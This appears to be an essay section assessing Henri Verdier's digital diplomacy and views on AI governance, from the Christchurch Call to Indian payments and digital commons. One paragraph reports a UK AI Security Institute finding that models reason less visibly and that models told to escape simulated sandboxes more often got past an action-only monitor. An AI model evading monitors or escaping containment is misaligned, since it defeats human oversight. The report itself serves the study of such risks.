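Civil-society groups objected first to how the two governments had made the Call. Jordan Carter of InternetNZ recounted in *Reporting back* that New Zealand's government consulted him on drafts, but the pace left little time to consult other associations. About forty people from research, civil liberties and anti-terrorism groups met Ardern in Paris the day before the launch, when the text was essentially finished. Carter and Salwa Toko of the French Digital Council represented civil society at the summit table but could not speak. Global Partners Digital (2019) warned that governments rushing to deal with one threat could overlook human rights and the open internet.

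The Dangerous Speech Project's *Response to the Christchurch Call* found the text much too vague. The Call did not clearly define terrorism or violent extremism, so a government could use it to press companies to remove political dissenters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, argued that driving extremist material underground could make attackers harder to identify.

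The Call's defenders could point to its repeated references to human rights and its narrow subject. The decision to deal only with violent extremist content had encouraged Carter's advisory group. But the references to human rights do not settle what counts as extremism, because governments promised to enforce laws that each of them writes for itself, and the Call covered more definitions as the secretariat recruited more states.

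Verdier's office and its New Zealand partners responded to the complaint about consultation by setting up an advisory network of 44 civil-society organisations in 2020, which they consulted once a month on how to carry out the commitments. Associations now had a place in the follow-up, which they had lacked in the drafting, though only two of the 44 were French. *Christchurch Call second anniversary*, from New Zealand's foreign ministry, records that 34 governments, eight companies and 30 civil-society organisations took part in the online summit of May 2021.

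### Algorithms and the move to a foundation

Progress was slower on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users see next. At a round table on the morning of the launch, Ardern had asked whether outsiders could examine the effects of these systems without making companies reveal proprietary information. By September 2019, some companies were thought to be more willing to help than others.

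Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022 showed how much voluntary commitments depend on the goodwill of a company's owners. The NZ Herald quoted an observer who said that the entire team New Zealand's government had planned to work with was gone, and that the work outlined that September was unlikely to happen. A change of owner can undo years of diplomacy without anyone formally breaking a promise.

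The Call's leaders kept algorithms on the agenda and added AI. In 2023, New Zealand named Ardern as its special envoy to work with its co-leader, France. The government said then that work was under way on how algorithms affect radicalisation and on the implications of AI, according to Scoop's *Jacinda Ardern appointed Special Envoy for the Christchurch Call*. MFAT's *Christchurch Call* gives May 2024 as the date of the announcement that the Call would become a non-government organisation. Ash, another New Zealander, became the first chief executive of the Christchurch Call Foundation while Verdier was still ambassador.

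### The Paris Call of 2018 and the Paris Peace Forum

Verdier inherited the Paris Call of 2018, an appeal to governments, companies and associations to cooperate on nine principles of online security. His job was to promote it and keep its supporters active.

By the time of his office's 2019 report, the Paris Call had the support of 78 states, 634 companies and business associations, 343 civil-society organisations and 29 public or local authorities, nearly 1,100 in all. The Christchurch Call had a small fraction of that number. General principles are easier to accept than a promise to remove videos immediately, so the larger figure does not mean that the Paris Call had more effect. The Christchurch signatories were also responding to a specific video that nobody wanted to defend, and an existing organisation, GIFCT, could do the work.

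Verdier's office ran an online platform where supporters could exchange views, and in January 2020 he launched a consultation on what they wanted from the Call. More than 100 representatives replied. If each represented a different supporter, about a tenth of all supporters took part, which is a useful indication of how many were actively involved. In June, Verdier sent a summary of the answers to the supporters and to France's partners at the UN.

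The Paris Peace Forum, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and associations present joint projects, provided a public occasion to follow up on both calls. Verdier's office marked the Paris Call's first anniversary there in November 2019, the same day it launched the European network of digital ambassadors. The next year's forum included a preliminary report on whether supporters of the Christchurch Call were keeping their commitments. The annual meeting gave organisers a fixed date by which they needed something to report, though it could not compel anyone to act.

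Giving evidence to the Assemblée nationale in March 2026, Verdier cited both calls as examples of France moving ahead of the rest of Europe. He thought Europe was the right level for regulation but saw no need to wait for consensus on other matters. Speed is the best argument for a call. Governments evidently believe that a signature can be held against them, contrary to the usual objection that signing has no consequences. The United States declined to sign the Christchurch Call. When Verdier's office reported on 2019, France had not signed the final version of the Contract for the Web, a set of commitments proposed by Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web Foundation, although it agreed with many of the ideas.

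## The approach to AI governance he argued for

Verdier had worked out most of his views on technology and power, using online maps and social networks as his examples, before he applied them to AI. He explained them most fully at two hearings in the French parliament. The Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Henri Verdier* (2020) records what he told deputies as ambassador on 15 October 2020. He testified again, under oath, on 10 March 2026, after leaving the post, and criticised particular laws and contracts more openly (Assemblée nationale, *Audition*, 2026).

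### Strategic autonomy

In 2020 Verdier told deputies that a country could pursue digital sovereignty through protectionism behind a firewall or through hegemony, and that France proposed a third way, strategic autonomy. He defined this as France's ability to make its own decisions on privacy, industrial policy and cybersecurity, and to ban certain suppliers. He argued that such autonomy takes nothing away from other countries, so France could be sovereign alongside Germany or Spain and offer the same model to partners in Africa and Latin America.

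He illustrated the lack of autonomy with Google Maps. In 2018 Google changed its prices for websites that used its maps, and some users' bills rose a hundredfold. Several sub-prefectures, which are local offices of the French state, closed websites because they couldn't afford 3,000 euros a year. They had depended on a service whose terms Google could change overnight.

Verdier said in 2020 that a supplier's French capital did not guarantee autonomy, and that being able to change suppliers could be part of a sovereignty strategy. In March 2026 he said it was not enough to change "the nationality of the tyrant". He used the phrase again about Palantir, the American data analysis company that works for France's domestic intelligence service. He had always thought the contract was a mistake, but he wanted Europe to develop its own capacity to process data rather than build a European Palantir.

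As ambassador, he also had to distinguish this idea from the sovereignty that authoritarian governments claim over the internet. In a 2022 interview with CEPA, a Washington think tank, he tied sovereignty to democracy, arguing that the people are sovereign only if the state is strong enough to carry out their decisions. He applied this to AI in The Journal's *World needs global regulation to manage Artificial Intelligence spread, French expert says*, an undated interview from his time in office. He said Europe should adopt neither Silicon Valley's approach nor China's, and should avoid being trapped in a new cold war between the two powers.

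Verdier argued that European countries should act together because doing so gives them more bargaining power. By his account, Google closed Google News in Spain when Spain tried to make it pay newspapers, and hinted that it would do the same in Germany. Once the EU adopted a copyright directive, Google began to pay.

The definition is useful because it suggests a practical test of how hard it would be to leave a supplier. In 2015 Verdier tried to add such a test to a large government cloud contract. The state would have had to show, before signing, that it could move to another service within fifteen days. The administration refused. The case of Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, shows the risk of depending on American suppliers. According to Verdier, American sanctions cut Guillou off overnight from Amazon and Uber, and even from some French services that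 relied on American payment companies.

But "strategic autonomy" is a broad term, chosen partly for tact. Verdier told the deputies in 2026 that French diplomats had learned to use it instead of "sovereignty" because some European partners associated that word with Chinese-style control. He also wanted to use four methods at once: start-ups, national integration of an industry, regulation and open standards. These can conflict, because a government that builds up a national champion may later find that company hard to regulate.

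Europe has less choice in AI than Verdier's formula implies. The strongest models in late 2026 are American and the best open-weight models are Chinese, so refusing both means accepting weaker tools. By his own test, though, an open-weight model is safer to depend on. Once a government has downloaded the model's weights (the numbers that make it work), the supplier can't raise the price or switch it off, although the government would still need someone to build the next version.

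### Existential risk, monopoly and languages

Verdier told The Journal that treating AI merely as an "existential risk" was an oversimplification, and that democracy was at stake. In *Are we moving towards global regulation of AI?* (Verdier, 2024), an interview published that May, he said he did not consider it a real possibility that AI would become autonomous and destroy humanity, "at least not with the models that are being developed right now". He saw monopoly as the greatest risk, because the economy, society and the media could come to depend on a few companies that no government was able to regulate. He thought governments had already made the mistake of leaving social networks alone until they were too large to redirect.

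His concern about languages came from visits to India and Brazil, which he said had more than 2,000 native languages between them. He believed that people would stop working in a language if nobody built good AI models for it, and that the language would then disappear. He expected Irish to be protected because it is an official language of the European Union.

That mechanism is plausible, but Irish is a doubtful example. Official status produces a good supply of translated text for training models, yet Irish remains a minority language in Ireland. Good models may be necessary for a small language to survive at work, but they can't make parents speak it to their children. Governments have at least taken up the problem. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron*, a summary of the president's speech in Delhi in February 2026, lists translation tools for Indian languages among France and India's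 joint projects.

After leaving office, Verdier kept to his view of existential risk. In *Towards a Collective Ownership of AI*, a 2026 essay published by the Open Government Partnership, he complained that discussions of "AI safety" had often focused on unknown future risks while present harms went unaddressed. His examples were Australia's Robodebt scandal, the algorithm that graded British A-level students and a Dutch system for detecting fraud. These did serious damage and are good evidence that people need a way to challenge automated decisions. But Robodebt relied largely on averaging people's incomes, and the grading algorithm was a statistical formula, so the examples are of little use in judging how dangerous advanced AI may become.

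People who put catastrophic risk first argue that governments can compensate the victims of a bad algorithm but may be unable to recover from losing control of a very capable system. By late 2026, several heads of AI companies were worried enough about this to ask for a slower pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed mandatory risk assessments, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026).

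Company heads have commercial reasons to favour some rules over others. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". But some evidence also comes from outside the companies. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When researchers told recent models to escape from weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often got past a monitor that could see only their actions.

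This weakens Verdier's position, though it doesn't show that catastrophe is likely. In 2024 he limited his judgement to the models then in development, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable. He needed a new argument for setting the risk aside, but his 2026 essay doesn't contain one.

His worry about monopoly is still a good one, and strict safety rules could make the problem worse, since large companies can afford tests and assessments more easily than small ones. The two sides disagree most sharply over open models. In 2024 Verdier wanted models that everyone could use freely, and public money to train them. People worried about misuse object that nobody can recall a model once it has been downloaded. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has reported a marked rise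 since September 2026 in attacks that pair automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen, so this is a drawback of openness but not a decisive argument against it.

### Rules that are "smart and small"

Verdier supported regulation but wanted it to be "smart and small". As ambassador, he told The Journal that the Suez Canal agreement was seven pages long and the Channel Tunnel treaty 7,000. He repeated the comparison at the 2026 hearing and attributed it to a member of the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. He added that the tunnel agreement had lasted three months before general bankruptcy.

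The story is doubtful. Seven pages is plausible for the Suez concession, a short grant by Egypt's ruler in the 1850s. But the Channel Tunnel treaty, which France and Britain signed in Canterbury in 1986, has only twenty articles. The figure of 7,000 pages could at most describe the project's contracts and loan agreements. Eurotunnel did get into financial trouble, but it suspended interest payments in 1995, more than a year after the tunnel opened, mainly because construction had cost far more than planned.

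Brevity did not prevent disputes over the Suez project either. Egypt and the canal company quarrelled over the labour and land promised in the concession, and in 1864 Napoleon III, as arbitrator, ordered Egypt to pay the company 84 million francs. Another agreement, the 1888 Convention of Constantinople, was needed to settle the rules for ships of all nations.

In 2026, Verdier complained that the EU's AI Act ran to 450 pages and that nobody could explain it any more. He blamed lobbyists, saying their method in Brussels was to make everything more complicated. By contrast, he called the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act "magnificent", elegant and concise.

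The version of the AI Act that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024 was about 450 pages long, but the final law takes up 144 pages in the EU's Official Journal. The Digital Services Act takes up 102 pages there. The AI Act is therefore about 40% longer, which hardly explains why Verdier criticised it but praised the Digital Services Act.

His better argument was about the design of the Digital Services Act. The Act lets companies choose how to deal with terrorist content, harassment or hate and requires them to account for what they have done, without making the state or the EU the judge of truth. It is closer to the Christchurch Call than to a detailed technical code, except that the EU can impose fines. Because the law doesn't prescribe a particular method, a regulator can use the same approach as technology changes.

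Even so, the detail left out of a short law often ends up in guidelines, codes of practice and court rulings. A small firm may prefer a long rule it can follow to a short one it needs a lawyer to interpret. Length is at best a rough warning sign, and it matters more whether a firm can tell what it must do and whether an authority can check that it has done it.

In 2024 Verdier doubted that AI needed an entirely new framework, and thought the EU's data protection law, the rules on publishers' responsibility and two or three other existing texts might be enough. Data protection law can govern the use of personal information, and publishers' liability can help with deepfakes. It is less clear which existing text would have required a developer to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it.

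At the 2026 hearing, he said he had not studied the EU's proposed "digital omnibus" in detail but saw some merit in cutting paperwork if the protections stayed in place. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The delay gives companies more time but doesn't make the rules easier to understand.

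Political pressure may be a bigger problem for Europe's laws than poor drafting. Verdier told the deputies that the large technology companies had been calmly preparing to comply with the Digital Services Act until American politics changed. By his account, JD Vance then threatened that the United States would leave NATO if the EU fined an American social network under the act. Verdier was unsure whether Europe's laws would survive such pressure, however well drafted they were.

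### Indian payments and digital commons

Competition law acts against monopolies once they exist. Verdier also wanted governments to build systems that make monopolies harder to form. His favourite example was India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), part of what Indians call digital public infrastructure. Sharma (2025) describes this infrastructure as shared, secure and interoperable systems for delivering public and private services. According to Renaissance Numérique, Verdier worked to support it in France's relations with India as ambassador.

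Every Indian bank must offer the same free interfaces, so a new payment service doesn't have to negotiate with each bank, and more than 600 services compete. Verdier said in March 2026 that Google had a majority of the market but couldn't shut the others out because it owned neither the data nor the infrastructure.

The first part of that claim was wrong. Entrackr (2025) put Google Pay's share of transactions in October 2025 at about 35%. PhonePe, whose main owner is the American retailer Walmart, led with 45%. Two American-owned apps therefore handled about four-fifths of the payments and hundreds of others shared the rest, so the market looks even more concentrated than his example suggested.

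India's payments authority has tried to limit any one app to 30% of the market, but at the end of 2024 it postponed the deadline by two years (Outlook Business, 2026). *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that the two largest apps' combined share had fallen from 85.1% to 77% in the two years to October 2026, but that each was still above the limit. Open interfaces had let competitors in, but most customers still chose the same two apps.

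Verdier's main point still holds. A dominant app on a public system has less power than one whose company owns the system, because customers can switch to another app and still pay the same people. This is the kind of autonomy he had in mind, and it doesn't depend on the app's nationality.

He also said that such infrastructure was cheap because it consisted mainly of interfaces and standards, without large data centres. Running it still costs money. In September 2026 India planned to charge merchants 0.4% on certain UPI payments, which made up about 4% of merchant transaction volume, according to Business Standard's *Higher-than-expected 40 bps UPI fee set to boost fintech earnings* (2026). By October the government was considering delaying the fee by a few months, according to VCCircle's *India considers delaying UPI payment fee rollout* (2026).

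At the hearing, Verdier described the Indian designers' rules for when the state should step in: when a monopoly might capture a market, when a service benefits so many people that public funding is simpler than charging for each use, and when a middleman serves two sides and could cheat either. He gave the example of Bangalore's rickshaw drivers, whose union used an open standard to commission a booking app for about 5,000 euros instead of giving up 40% of their income to Uber.

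AI is harder than payments because a payment is a simple, standard operation, and a shared interface is most of what it needs. A common interface for AI would make it easier to switch between models, but it wouldn't produce a competing model, which requires expensive chips, data and research. This is presumably why in 2024 Verdier called public funding for open models "the real battle".

Verdier supported digital commons, shared resources such as Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and Linux that no single firm owns. He argued in 2026 that they stop any one company from taking control of everything, though he acknowledged they need constant support. In his view, Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had become completely dependent on Google's money and developers.

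As ambassador, Verdier backed a European consortium for digital commons, through which member states can build and run shared digital infrastructure. Open Future's *The European Commission Launches Digital Commons EDIC* (2025) traces the project to France's EU presidency in 2022, which fits Verdier's recollection that negotiations with Brussels took three years. France, Germany, Italy and the Netherlands applied on 8 July 2025, and the European Commission's *Commission to launch Digital Commons EDIC to support sovereign European digital infrastructure* (2025) announced its approval on 29 October.

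The consortium's planned budget was almost 2.5 million euros from the EU and just over 2.8 million from the member states, according to Digital Government's *Application for EDIC Digital Commons Submitted* (2025). Verdier estimated that French ministries spend 2 billion euros a year on software licences, which is roughly the consortium's entire budget every day.

By April 2026, Luxembourg had nevertheless joined the Digital Commons EDIC as a member, and six other countries and the Belgian region of Flanders had joined as observers. Direction interministérielle du numérique's *Digital Commons EDIC takes shape with more countries, director and first projects* (2026) lists the consortium's first projects, which include a 100-day challenge to build open-source components and a pilot for a European fund to support critical open software. These could reduce governments' dependence on particular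 office tools. The consortium is far too small to train a leading AI model, and its first projects do not suggest that it intends to.

Verdier's 2026 essay for the Open Government Partnership is mostly about deliberation, although its title refers to a more ambitious goal, collective ownership of AI. He wants those affected by AI to have a continuing say in how it develops, and cites an AI ethics code in the Dominican Republic, a bill that civil society and academics are drafting in Colombia, and a coordination mechanism in Nigeria. He doesn't explain who would own the models, data or computers, or how the owners would pay for them.

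In *Collective ownership of AI*, Furendal distinguishes two reasons for such ownership. The first is justice, since companies trained their models on shared data and the public should receive a fair part of the value. The second is democratic control. Verdier relies almost entirely on the second, which makes his case weaker than his title suggests, because a parliament can regulate a company without owning it. *AI as commons* makes a more practical proposal: public procurement should favour projects that communities really control, rather than "open-source" models that corporations have co-opted. Verdier, who once ran the state's digital directorate, was well placed to develop such an idea.

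### Model size and industrial AI

At the March 2026 hearing, Verdier said that Europe was trapped in a "race to gigantism". He said it had accepted that one or two enormous systems, with trillions of parameters and vast data centres, would inevitably dominate AI, while China, India and many European researchers did not believe this. He regarded Europe's acceptance of this idea as a form of ideological domination.

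He wanted Europe to concentrate on industrial AI, which would learn from factory data that is not public and would need a business model other than advertising. He suggested, as a possible goal, using digital technology to cut factories' use of energy and raw materials by 30%. He offered the number as an illustration and gave no evidence that it was achievable.

French policy was less one-sided. According to Digital Watch, Macron had contrasted India's small language models with France's investment in large European ones, such as Mistral's, in his Delhi speech a month earlier. When a deputy asked about a giant AI campus planned near Paris with money from Abu Dhabi, Verdier replied cautiously that France needed foreign investment and that a data centre was too heavy to leave the country overnight.

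The evidence from late 2026 goes against Verdier's view of the AI race. The strongest models still come from a few American companies that spend enormous sums, and the best open models trail them by some months. China is also a poor example of a country turning away from large models, since the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open model with a trillion parameters, in 2025. Verdier described large language models as a technology for the market and for marketing. That description was already out of date in March 2026, when programmers and scientists were using them every day.

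Falling costs help his case for industrial AI more. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on one PhD-level science test cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. A manufacturer that needs only last year's AI capabilities can therefore buy them for a small fraction of last year's price.

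But these are the costs of using a model, not of training one, so they help European factories more than they help a European government that wants its own model. Cheap models may also be good partly because developers often train small models on the output of larger ones. Europe could do well in industrial AI without winning the race to build the largest models, but it would probably still depend on the developers who kept building them.
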